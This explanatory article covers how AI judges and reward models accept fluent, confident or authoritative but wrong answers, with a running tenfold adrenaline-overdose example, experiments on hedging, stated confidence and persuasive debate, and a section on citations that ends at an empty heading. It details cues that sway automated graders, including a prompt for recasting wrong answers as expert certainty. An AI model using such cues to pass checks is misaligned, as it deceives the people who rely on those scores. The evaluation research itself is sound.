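# AI judges that accept fluent, confident but wrong specialist answers

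## What it means for an AI judge to defer to a wrong answer

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that grades answers. It scores a single answer to a question or picks the better of two, and the answers usually come from another language model. Researchers mostly call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It has spread quickly because expert graders are slow and expensive, and language models produce far more text than experts can read. One mistake AI judges make is to accept a wrong answer because it sounds as if an expert wrote it.

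Suppose a clinical question asks how much adrenaline to inject into the muscle of an adult with anaphylaxis, a sudden and life-threatening allergic reaction. One answer reads, "Inject 5 mg of adrenaline into the thigh muscle. Do it again after five minutes if they are no better." Another reads, "First-line management is prompt intramuscular adrenaline, 5 mg into the anterolateral mid-thigh, repeated at five-minute intervals in the absence of clinical improvement." The usual adult dose is 0.5 mg, so both answers are wrong by a factor of ten and would put a patient in the same danger.

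Suppose an AI judge rejects the first answer and accepts the second. Both give the same dose, so the dose cannot explain the difference. The judge has deferred to the second answer because of a cue, meaning a feature of how an answer is presented (its tone, its length, a citation) that does not make it more correct.

### How AI judges grade, and who relies on them

AI judges come in two forms, which *JudgeStealer* (2026) compares. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model given written instructions. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and the criteria, and the model replies with a verdict and often its reasons. A reward model gives an answer a single score, usually without reasons. Which answers it scores highly depends on its training data, typically people's choices between answers. Developers use these scores to train other models.

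Either form can grade answers one at a time (pointwise judging), compare two and pick the better one (pairwise judging), or rank a longer list. A judge that grades the two adrenaline answers separately can and should reject both. A pairwise judge that has to choose between them does no harm by choosing the specialist one, because the two are equally wrong. A pairwise judge defers to a wrong answer only when it picks that answer over a right one, such as the polished 5 mg answer over a plain "0.5 mg into the thigh".

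The other big difference is whether the judge receives the correct answer, as it does in reference-based judging but not in reference-free judging. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests reference-free judging. The judge receives the question, an image and the candidate answer, and the experimenters use the correct answer only to check the verdict. If the correct answer is "0.5 mg", a judge that has it needs only to compare two numbers, while a judge without it has to recall the dose or work it out.

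Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of ways to grade written legal answers, reports that AI judges without a reference agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models scored single answers from 1 to 5. The answer people preferred got the higher score in 67.8% of cases without a reference and 73.6% with one. The comparison was with people's preferences, not with correct answers, so the gain for catching wrong doses could be larger or smaller.

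Giving the judge a reference answer does not guarantee correct grading either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and asked judges to grade by it. Grading became much less reliable across a broad set of models, because the judges disregarded the reference and relied on what they had learned in training. Disregarding the reference happened to favour the truth in that experiment, but it would favour a wrong answer wherever the reference was right and the judge's own belief was wrong.

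A list of criteria gives an AI judge some guidance, but less than a full model answer does. The criteria can be general, such as accuracy and clarity, or an expert can write a rubric for the specific question. Nagl finds that task-specific rubrics do the most to improve agreement between AI judges and human graders in law, and legal benchmarks have moved towards them since 2025.

Researchers disagree about whether pairwise judging is safer than scoring answers one at a time. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, argued that single-answer scores without a reference are easily swayed by context and that comparing two answers reduces the problem. Some later evidence supports this. In one legal benchmark that Nagl reviews, GPT-5.4 tracked practising attorneys' ranking of answers better when it compared pairs than when it applied rubrics. But Pakull, Warmer and colleagues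 (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, reported the opposite pattern in six open-weight models tested on German hospital documents. Chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.62 to 0.87 when the models scored single texts, but 0.20 to 0.50 when they compared pairs. The models scored and compared different kinds of document, which may explain part of the gap.

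People now rely widely on these verdicts, including in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Chen, 2026) found AI judges concentrated in decision support, clinical text processing, medical question answering and patient communication. It also found that their agreement with experts is often moderate to strong but varies a good deal by task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sorted 49 healthcare studies by the judge's purpose. In 37, the judge only measured other systems. In nine, it worked alongside other models, checking their output and sending back feedback. In three, its scores trained a model. Single-answer scoring was the main method in 42 of the 49.

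Pakull and colleagues point out that clinicians, developers and hospital governance bodies may consult AI judges' scores when they choose a model, so a wrong verdict can affect that choice. They calculated that replacing their expert panel with an AI judge would put 57.2% of the single-answer ratings in a different category, change 41.7% of the pairwise winners, and miss 10.2% of the clinical errors. These figures include every kind of disagreement, so measuring how much of it is deference requires a stricter definition and a different experiment.

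### Deference as a causal claim

An AI judge defers when a cue causes it to accept or favour a wrong answer. The evidence for this is that the verdict changes when only the cue changes. If something else changes too, that could explain the different verdict.

It is tempting to skip both. One could collect a few thousand graded answers, split them into assured and hesitant ones, and compare the average scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain why this fails. Suppose someone wants to know whether a reward model likes a cheerful tone, and the gloomy answers in the collection also happen to contain more typing errors. The cheerful answers will score higher even if the reward model is indifferent to tone. In the same way, assured medical answers might score well simply because better-informed writers produce more of them. The quantity that matters is the average effect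 of changing the one feature while everything else stays fixed:

average effect = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Here X is the question, Y(1) is an answer with the feature, Y(0) is the same answer without it, R is the score, and E is the average over many questions.

Y(0) and Y(1) are hard to produce. Researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer and change only one feature, but the model changes other things too. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, corrected typing errors in nearly every rewrite, whatever it had been asked to alter. To deal with this, they have the model make a cheerful answer gloomy and then cheerful again, and they compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have been through the same corrections, so the effects of those corrections cancel out. This gives the true effect provided that the stray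 changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score independently of the feature under study.

Ye and colleagues say that the changes they make to answers in their tests must not alter whether an answer is correct, should keep its meaning as far as possible, and must still be large enough to notice. The same rule applies to all work of this kind, but it is hard to follow strictly. Even in the adrenaline pair, "anterolateral mid-thigh" is more exact than "thigh muscle", which a strict examiner could count as a difference in content. A small difference in score between the two answers would therefore prove little, but a change from "wrong" to "right" on the dose would be hard to explain by how each answer describes the thigh.

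Three other things can put a wrong answer through, and each calls for a different remedy.

Ignorance is the simplest reason a judge might accept a wrong answer. A judge that doesn't know the adult dose of adrenaline may accept both versions. This is no better for the patient, but the presentation didn't cause the mistake, and a judge that wrote in the right dose before grading would presumably reject both. Li and colleagues worry particularly about judges from the same model family as the system being tested, because the two share training data and therefore have the same gaps in knowledge. Ordinary measures of agreement cannot distinguish accurate grading from this shared ignorance.

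Leniency is a general readiness to accept answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models it simply. With probability P_c the judge assesses an answer properly; otherwise it marks the answer correct with probability P_+, whatever the answer contains, and this probability is high for a lenient judge. The judge therefore accepts a share P_c + (1 − P_c)P_+ of right answers and rejects a share P_c + (1 − P_c)(1 − P_+) of wrong ones.

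Real judges can be very lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid. Putting 96% and 25% into the model above gives a P_c of about 0.21 and a P_+ of about 0.95, which describes a judge that properly assesses about one item in five and accepts nearly all the rest. *OSReward* (2026) found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection among judges of AI agents that operate a computer, and still about two to one among the strongest judges.

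Leniency varies even between judges with similar accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale, with accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3%. The leniency rate fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with a long and detailed one. A judge can be lenient without any cue that an answer is expert, accepting the blunt adrenaline answer as well as the polished one, whereas a deferring judge is more likely to accept the polished one. The same judge can be lenient to begin with and more so when an answer sounds expert.

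The third related behaviour, treating polish as a sign of correctness, is the most awkward to classify because it may not be a fault. Polish and correctness often go together. In a hypothetical pool, 80 of 100 specialist-sounding answers are right, but only 30 of 100 plain ones are. A judge with no medical knowledge could accept all the specialist-sounding answers, reject all the plain ones, and be right 75% of the time, compared with 55% if it accepted everything.

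Accepting the 20 specialist-sounding wrong answers is still deference by the definition above, since a plainer wording would have changed the verdict. But the objection does show that deferring can be a sensible policy for a judge that cannot check the content. How well the policy works depends on how closely polish tracks correctness in the pool. That link is less trustworthy when the answers come from language models, because a model can write in the specialist register whether or not it has the dose right. Training a system against a judge's scores weakens the link further, since it favours whatever features raise those scores. Nagl reports a mild form of this from earlier work on Swiss law exams, where prompts tuned against a strict AI judge suited that judge in particular and carried over less well to others.

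When researchers attach the same cue to right and wrong answers alike, they deliberately remove any information the cue carried, and the judge has no way to detect this. The experiment then measures how heavily the judge relies on the cue. Whether that reliance is excessive depends on the answers the judge will evaluate in use, and on whether it could have checked the dose instead.

Some cues are also evidence. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff repeated most of Ye and colleagues' bias tests in October 2026. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), they note that the citations in those tests are invented and sometimes implausible. A judge may be right to mark an answer down for an invented citation.

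### Measuring it

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. It is a poor one here, because it lets opposite errors cancel. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge that accepts everything scores 50%, the same as a judge that tosses a coin. Cai and colleagues therefore report two rates, one for each kind of answer:

CRR = share of wrong answers that the judge rejects (correct rejection rate)

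IRR = share of right answers that the judge rejects (incorrect rejection rate)

A good judge has a high CRR and a low IRR. From the two rates one can calculate two further quantities, which come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out faint signals from noise:

d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the center of the bell curve. It is 0 for a share of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The first quantity, d', is called discriminability and measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The second, c, is called the criterion and measures how convincing an answer must be for the judge to accept it. At c = 0, the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it rejects right ones. A judge with a lower c accepts answers more readily.

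The formulas come from a model in which each answer gives the judge an impression of how right it looks, expressed as a single number. The impressions from wrong answers form a bell curve centered on −d'/2, those from right answers form an equally wide curve centered on +d'/2, and the judge rejects any answer whose impression is below c. The CRR is the share of the wrong-answer curve below c, so z(CRR) = c + d'/2. The IRR is the share of the right-answer curve below c, so z(IRR) = c − d'/2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d', and averaging them gives c.

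Suppose a judge grades 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. It then grades the same 200 answers again with a cue added to each, such as a more confident tone.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 100 | 60 | 45 |
| Right answers rejected, of 100 | 20 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 67% |
| Discriminability, d' | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Criterion, c | −0.29 | −0.68 |
| Answers passed, of 200 | 120 | 144 |

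Adding the cue lowers the judge's accuracy by only three points, which many people would put down to noise, but the number of wrong answers it accepts rises from 40 to 55. The judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, with d' near 1.1 both times, but c falls by about 0.38, which means it accepts answers more readily. The table also separates leniency from deference. The judge was already somewhat lenient without the cue, with c at −0.29, and the further drop is deference to the cue.

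Accuracy can mislead even more when the mix of answers is uneven. Suppose the same judge, with the same rates, grades a set in which 90% of the answers are right, as they might be for a strong medical model. Its accuracy now rises from 78% to about 85% when the cue appears, because it wrongly rejects fewer of the many right answers. But its chance of accepting a wrong answer still rises from 40% to 55%. The cue also misleads anyone who uses the judge to estimate how good the answering model is. In the balanced set, half the answers are right, but the judge's pass rate rises from 60% to 72%.

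A fall in c means that the judge accepts answers more readily across the board, but it does not show why. The judge may have lowered its bar, or every answer may look a little better to it. Both produce the same numbers, because acceptance depends only on the distance between the judge's impression of an answer and its bar.

Other single figures can also mislead. One is the flip rate, the share of a judge's correct rejections that the cue turns into acceptances. Cai and colleagues object that a judge that rejects 80 wrong answers and flips on 40 of them has the same 50% flip rate as one that rejects four and flips on two, although the first makes twenty times as many additional errors.

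Pairwise tests mostly use a different measure, the robustness rate. Researchers record the verdict on each original prompt, add or change the cue, and ask again:

robustness rate = share of verdicts that stay the same after the change

Its weakness is that judges sometimes change their verdicts for no reason at all. Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts twice and found that Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, repeated 90.7% of its verdicts on one set of questions, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98.2%. Without a correction the first would look more biased than the second merely for being less steady. They therefore measure this consistency rate and subtract:

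excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

The excess is the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added, minus the share that change when the same question is simply repeated. It can be slightly too low for an inconsistent judge, because a chance change can undo one that the cue caused. Lukassen and colleagues call the excess a bias only when its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 percentage points, so that tiny effects don't count even if they are statistically detectable.

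In the worked example, the cue changed at least 24 of 200 verdicts, 15 on wrong answers and nine on right ones, so the robustness rate is at most 88%. If sending the prompts again without the cue had changed six verdicts, the consistency rate would be 97% and the excess at least 9 points. The excess counts all changes alike, whether a wrong answer now passes, a right answer now passes or a right answer now fails. A large excess is therefore a reason to look for deference, but does not establish it.

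### Where the cue sits, and what it sits on

In a pairwise test, whether the cue raises or lowers a judge's accuracy depends on which answer carries it. Suppose a judge biased toward citations picks the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs. Adding a citation to the worse answer in every pair might lower that to 55, while adding it to the better answer instead might raise it to 82. The same bias causes both changes, so the higher score doesn't reflect better judgment. For a judge biased against citations, accuracy would rise when the worse answer has the citation and fall when the better one does.

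A test that places a cue on only one side can therefore miss a bias altogether. Ye and colleagues put padding, the extra words that make an answer longer, on the worse answer, and their examples do the same with citations and with claims that most people prefer an answer. This placement can catch a judge that rewards the cue, which is how deference in the sense of the adrenaline example would show. But a judge that penalizes the cue passes such a test easily and may even become more accurate. For this reason, Lukassen and colleagues repeated the padding and citation tests with the cue on the better answer. Single-answer tests also need the cue on both wrong and right answers. Attaching it only to wrong answers shows whether the CRR falls but gives no IRR, and without an IRR nobody can tell whether the judge became less discerning or just more generous.

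The "worse" answer in such tests is often correct. Ye and colleagues drew about 500 questions from collections of school mathematics, competition mathematics and science problems for their tests of length, emotional tone and faulty reasoning. According to Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote two answers to each question. Both reach the correct result, but one is clearer and more coherent. A judge that switches to the less clear answer once it is longer is judging the writing badly, but the answer it prefers is still correct. This is easy to overlook because Ye and colleagues illustrate nearly all the biases they study with a plain error, the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8.

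Lukassen and colleagues test the effects of citations and majority opinion on different material, a set of 439 questions on subjects from programming to role play. Each question has one answer that a public dataset marks as preferred and one that it marks as rejected, though they concede that some rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. If a cue changes a judge's verdict on such a pair, it shows that the cue influences the judge, but not how often the same cue would lead the judge to accept a definite error, such as a tenfold overdose. That rate might be lower, since a definite error gives the judge a reason to resist the cue, or higher, if the judge cannot detect the error. Only tests that contain wrong answers can measure it.

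In medicine, even the weaker kind of test is rare. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 36 reported no test for bias. One tested whether length affected the verdict, and none tested whether formatting did.

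## Confident and hedged wording

An assertive answer commits its writer fully to a claim, and a hedged answer does so only partly. "The adult dose is 0.5 mg" is assertive, "The adult dose is unquestionably 0.5 mg" is more so, and "I think the adult dose is 0.5 mg" is hedged. All three give the same correct dose. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual hedging devices: phrases such as "I believe" and "perhaps", verbs such as "might", approximators such as "sort of", and openings such as "it seems like".

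A hedge can be evidence of error or merely a cue, depending on who wrote it. Suppose a writer answering questions about drug doses hedges 60% of their wrong answers and 20% of their right ones. A hedge from this writer triples the odds that the answer is wrong, so a judge that cannot check the dose has good reason to mark the answer down. Another writer ends every answer with "Please consult a qualified professional." This routine disclaimer looks careful but gives no information about whether the dose is right, because it follows every answer. A real caveat usually names what is in doubt ("0.5 mg for an adult, but I am not sure about a toddler"), while a routine disclaimer would fit any answer.

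Language models produce a lot of empty caveats. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguished genuine markers of uncertainty from performed ones. The density of performed markers was 0.114 in text by language models, compared with 0.057 in text by human experts and 0.058 in text by other people. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models' hedges often didn't match their internal confidence. People also hedge out of habit. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research in which women hedged more than men even when they were equally confident and equally expert.

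A judge that marks down every hedge will often be penalizing a habit of wording. If it has the correct answer, it doesn't need hedges to grade the response.

### Adding phrases of certainty and doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges in exactly that position. The material was 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing to general-knowledge questions, each with a human verdict on whether it was right. GPT-4o then produced two more versions of every answer, one with a phrase of certainty ("I am confident") and one with a phrase of doubt ("I'm not sure"), under instructions to leave the meaning alone. The phrases were the 20 of each kind that language models use most. Five judges received the question, the reference answer and one version, and marked it correct or incorrect. These are the results for GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and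 156 wrong:

| Judge | Right answers accepted: certain / plain / doubtful | Wrong answers accepted: certain / plain / doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.1% / 95.0% / 47.8% | 38.4% / 53.2% / 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.4% / 94.8% / 91.8% | 26.3% / 32.1% / 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.9% / 82.6% / 77.4% | 8.9% / 14.7% / 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% / 86.5% / 88.5% | 8.6% / 8.3% / 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% / 92.7% / 73.7% | 16.7% / 17.9% / 11.4% |

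Two of the judges accepted far fewer right answers when the answers expressed doubt. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 19 points, and Llama-3-8B accepted barely half as many. The rates for the other three judges changed by about five points or less, with GPT-4-turbo accepting slightly more answers when they expressed doubt.

Phrases of certainty raised the judges' acceptance of wrong answers only slightly, if at all. Four of the five judges accepted fewer wrong answers when such a phrase was present, and GPT-4-turbo accepted 0.3 points more. For New Bing's answers, the largest increase was 1.3 points.

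Expressions of doubt make GPT-4o a stricter judge, raising its signal-detection criterion from −0.27 to 0.29. They also make it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, lowering its discriminability from 2.37 to 1.84. Expressions of certainty move the criterion only to −0.19 and leave discriminability almost unchanged at 2.32.

The same benchmark had a pairwise part with 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o chose the correct response in 93.3% of pairs when both responses were plainly worded, and in 88.3% when the correct one expressed doubt and the incorrect one was plain. Llama-3-8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

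Adding a phrase of certainty to the incorrect response made all five judges less likely to choose it. When the correct response expressed doubt and the incorrect one claimed certainty, GPT-4o chose the correct response 90.3% of the time and Llama-3-8B did so 52.2% of the time. Both rates were slightly higher than when the incorrect response was worded plainly.

The phrases themselves may explain part of this. Some of the confident versions read strangely, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and a judge could mark them down for bad writing. Some of the phrases of doubt do more than hedge. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know" together make up about 15% of them, and a strict examiner might reasonably refuse credit for either. "Seems unlikely", at nearly 7%, can reverse a claim. Sensible grading may therefore explain some of GPT-4o's 19-point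 drop, though probably not most of it, since the most common phrases were milder.

The wording hardly affected people given the same task. Nine paid crowd workers, recruited through a university's online community, each graded 100 answers with the reference answer in view. Accuracy was 87.3% for the three who saw plain versions, 87.3% for the three who saw confident versions and 87.0% for the three who saw doubtful versions. The sample was small, and the workers only had to check whether two answers matched, but the AI judges were also given the reference answer.

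Judges can penalize doubt much more heavily when they have no reference answer. Llama-3-70B, which lost only three points in the table above, preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons. When GPT-4o's answers contained phrases of doubt, that share fell to 22.8%. A developer who relied on that judge would have picked the weaker model because the stronger one sounded less sure.

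### Later judges and more natural rewrites

The effect may be smaller in current judges, because all five of those tested are old and the wording generally affected larger models less. Later tests have mostly changed the tone of a whole answer instead of inserting a stock phrase.

Kharchenko and colleagues had seven models score answers to job-interview questions on a five-point rubric. Each answer came in a confident and a hedged version with the same content. Every model scored the hedged versions lower. They averaged 2.61, about 20% below the confident versions' 3.28. In their written reasons, the models cited a lack of detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although the detail was the same. Penalizing hedging is easier to defend here than it would be for a drug dose, because interview answers have no reference answer to be checked against and an employer may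 legitimately care how a candidate speaks.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one answer in a pair more assertive and measured how far the judges' verdicts shifted towards it. With the baseline prompt, the shift was 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. One alternative prompting method kept it to 2 points or less, while another produced shifts of 8 to 14. Assertive wording helped an answer here, unlike the phrases of certainty in the 2024 experiment. The measure counts any shift towards the assertive answer, right or wrong.

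*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a language model to rewrite an answer known to be wrong as an expert's statement of absolute certainty. The model must keep the claim the same and add no citations or sources. It also must not simply attach confident words at the start or end, which avoids the awkward sentences that may have spoiled some answers in the 2024 experiment. The suggested wording is still heavy ("It is an indisputable fact that..."), and a judge might accept it less readily than the understated confidence of a textbook.

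### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, went further by having a model argue for the false answer. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. One model explained the correct answer neutrally. Another, instructed to show no doubt, defended a known false answer in forceful, emotional language. Both had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. A third model read the two answers in random order, chose the one it judged correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The same model family filled all three roles. The five families tested were Llama 3.2, Mistral, Granite, Phi-4 and Qwen, all open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

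The basic result is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence:

weighted override rate = (total confidence in wrong verdicts) ÷ (total confidence in all verdicts)

The confidence in each verdict is the judge's own rating, rescaled to a maximum of 1, multiplied by the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

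Suppose a judge picks the false answer on 20 of 100 questions. If it is equally confident throughout, its error rate weighted by confidence is also 20%. If its confidence averages 0.4 when it is wrong and 0.7 when it is right, the weighted rate falls to 8 ÷ (8 + 56), or 12.5%. Mistakes are easier to catch in the second case, because a person could review the low-confidence verdicts.

The judges sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Agarwal and Khanna chart the weighted rate by topic, model and length rather than giving one overall figure. For most models, the rate was lowest with a limit of 90 to 120 words. Above that, Mistral's rate rose again while Phi-4's stayed fairly low. Most models also did worse on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on those designed to trick them.

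The judges usually stated lower confidence when they were wrong, but Phi-4, one of the two largest models in the test, was still fairly confident when it made mistakes. Mistral and Granite stated similar confidence whether they were right or wrong. A person who reviewed only the low-confidence verdicts from these three models would miss many of their errors.

The experiment can't establish that tone caused these errors, because it has no condition in which a model explains the same false answer neutrally. A small model may already believe a popular misconception, in which case the mistake is ignorance. The false answers also came with arguments. In one published example, on whether sharks can get cancer, the true answer simply states that they can, while the false one says "Absolutely not" and adds that sharks have a unique immune system. A judge that accepts the false answer may be responding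 to the assurance or to the reason. The result is best read as a warning about confident falsehoods in general, at least with small judges.

### How people handle assertive errors

People also miss errors in assertive text, at least when they have no reference answer. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make the models respond authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly, or gave no instruction about tone. Crowd workers, who were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, then marked each output for factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate. They call these annotations "expert", but they are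 language-model researchers, not specialists in the subjects of the texts.

In outputs generated without instructions about tone, the crowd workers found factual errors in 4.3% and the authors in 20.3%. The rates were 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive outputs, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious ones. The crowd workers' rate was therefore about a fifth of the authors' rate without tone instructions, about an eleventh for assertive outputs, and more than half for cautious ones.

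The comparison does not isolate the effect of tone, because the models wrote new text for each tone. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. They also included far more refusals (24% against 3.5%), which these figures exclude. An error in a short cautious paragraph may be easier to find than one in a long assertive guide. Still, the crowd workers reported fewer errors in the assertive outputs than in the ordinary ones, while the authors found more, and length alone does not obviously explain this difference.

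These crowd workers did much worse than the nine who graded short answers against a reference. Having a reference plausibly explains some of the difference, though it may not be the only cause because the tasks differ in many other ways. Someone who can see "1930s" in the answer key has little reason to rely on the writer's tone. Physicians who receive wrong advice from an AI system differ from both groups because they can compare it with what they learned in training.

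### Reward models and stated confidence

Hosking and colleagues also found that crowd workers' quality ratings rose with their assertiveness ratings (correlation 0.68). A reward model trained on such judgments can learn the preference for assertive answers and pass it on to the models it helps train.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models that has a chosen and a rejected answer for each question, and added a line to each answer stating the writer's confidence from 0 to 10. In the most useful comparison, the reward model scored the same answer twice with only the stated confidence changed, once to a random number from 7 to 10 and once to a number from 0 to 3.

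The two main models tested, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, consistently preferred the high number on both chosen and rejected answers. When the rejected answer had the high number and the chosen answer had the low one, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without the numbers. This is cleaner evidence than the debate experiment because the answer text never changes. However, a number at the end of an answer is an unusual cue, and "rejected" does not always mean factually wrong.

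Leng and colleagues then trained a reward model further to break the habit. For every question they made four versions: the chosen answer with high and with low confidence, and the rejected answer with high and with low confidence. Training minimised this loss:

loss = −E[log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) + log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))]

R and E again stand for the score and the average over questions, and σ is a function that turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the model for scoring a chosen answer higher when the answer states high confidence. The second rewards it for scoring a rejected answer higher when the answer states low confidence. After this training, the model preferred low confidence on rejected answers and ranked the original pairs about as well as before. So the preference for confidence did not come simply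 from an inability to tell good answers from bad. But the training used pairs whose answers clearly differed in quality, and a subtle error in a dose would be harder to judge.

Training against a reward model that gives higher scores to answers with high stated confidence should produce models that state high confidence, and Leng and colleagues found this too. On a set of common-sense questions, models trained on human preferences mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while earlier versions of the same models spread theirs more widely. The later versions' confidence does little to help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones, since they express it for both.

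Some training rewards can prevent a model from becoming overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared ways of rewarding stated confidence during training. Rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, left a small Qwen model well calibrated. Its confidence matched how often it was right. Other schemes left the same model overconfident.

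### Qualified answers also do well

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether answers full of conditions and exceptions lose, as they should if judges simply reward confidence. The researchers gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. For each pair, each judge said which answer was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as assertiveness, hedging and correctness. The researchers ran every attribute comparison with the answers in both orders and kept only the consistent results.

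The two reported figures are easy to confuse. The first is how often the answer with more of an attribute is also the one the dataset marks as better. These marks come from people, other AI systems or benchmark designers, so this figure does not measure what the judges prefer. The second is based on the judges' own verdicts. A statistical model predicts each judge's choice from all 87 attributes together, and the figure is the size of each attribute's weight in that model, scaled so that the average attribute has a weight of 1.

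| Attribute | Dataset prefers the answer with more of it | Size of weight in judges' own verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 78.8% | 3.94 |
| Calibration | 75.2% | 1.94 |
| Confidence | 65.2% | 0.83 |
| Assertiveness | 64.9% | 0.64 |
| Qualification | 64.6% | 0.64 |
| Acknowledgment of limitations | 58.5% | 1.04 |
| Hedging | 54.3% | 0.57 |

The 64.9% for assertiveness in the first column is weak evidence that any human or AI was rewarding assertiveness itself, although the column seems to show that assertiveness and qualification are rewarded equally. The column takes one attribute at a time and doesn't control for correctness or length. Of the 87 attributes, 84 have figures above 50%, including digression, which is only just above it, and assertiveness ranks 45th. Better answers in these datasets apparently have more of almost every attribute.

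The second column does adjust for the other attributes, including correctness as the judge sees it. In that column, assertiveness and qualification each have about a sixth of the weight of correctness. The weights measure size but not direction, so they don't show whether a judge rewarded or penalised the attribute. They could also understate the effect of tone, because if an assured answer looks more correct to the judge, the statistical model will credit that influence to correctness.

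Calibration, or whether an answer is as confident as it should be, is the attribute closest to what a good judge should care about. Its weight is large and, on average, positive. But when two judges picked opposite winners, they agreed on which answer was better calibrated only 62% of the time, compared with 89% for which hedged more and 85% for which was more assertive. This would be expected if spotting a hedge is easy but deciding whether it is justified requires knowing the correct answer.

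The evidence better supports the claim that many judges penalise doubt about the answer itself than the broader claim that judges reward confidence. Some signs of certainty raise an answer's rating, such as a high confidence number shown to a reward model, while others, such as a stock phrase, have no effect or lower it. This is compatible with qualifying an answer, because a qualified answer need not express doubt. For example, "0.5 mg for an adult, less for a small child" adds a condition but is still fully assertive.

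Combining confident wording with a caveat could help a wrong answer pass as correct. "5 mg for an adult, less for a small child" sounds both sure and careful, but if 5 mg is wrong, the caveat doesn't correct it. To test whether this wording misleads judges, one could give them four versions of the same wrong dose, with and without the caveat and with and without "I think", along with the same four versions of the right dose.

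## Citations, credentials and claims of expert approval

An AI judge defers to authority when it accepts a wrong answer because of a citation, a credential or a claim of expert approval, rather than because the answer itself sounds expert. For example, an answer that recommends 5 mg of adrenaline, a tenfold overdose, might cite an invented textbook, open with "As a consultant anaesthetist", or say that a specialist has checked the dose.

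Authority can be evidence as well as a source of bias. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages that bias readers of news, distinguishes the two by whether the authority accompanies evidence or replaces it. In one of its examples, a "leading nutrition expert" warns that a product's new formula could be devastating for children, but offers no findings. In the other, the same expert led a study published in The Lancet and reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes in a sample of 4,200, which a reader can check.

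For a citation to count as evidence, the source must exist and support the claim, and the judge needs some way to check this. Checking is often easy in law, where anyone can look up a cited case. The judges in the experiments below saw only text, so they had to rely on memory and plausibility. As with hedges, such a judge can learn something from the mere presence of a citation only if right and wrong answers carry citations at different rates. An anonymous claim of expert approval should get even less weight, since it takes one sentence to write and gives the judge nothing to look up.

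### Invented citations

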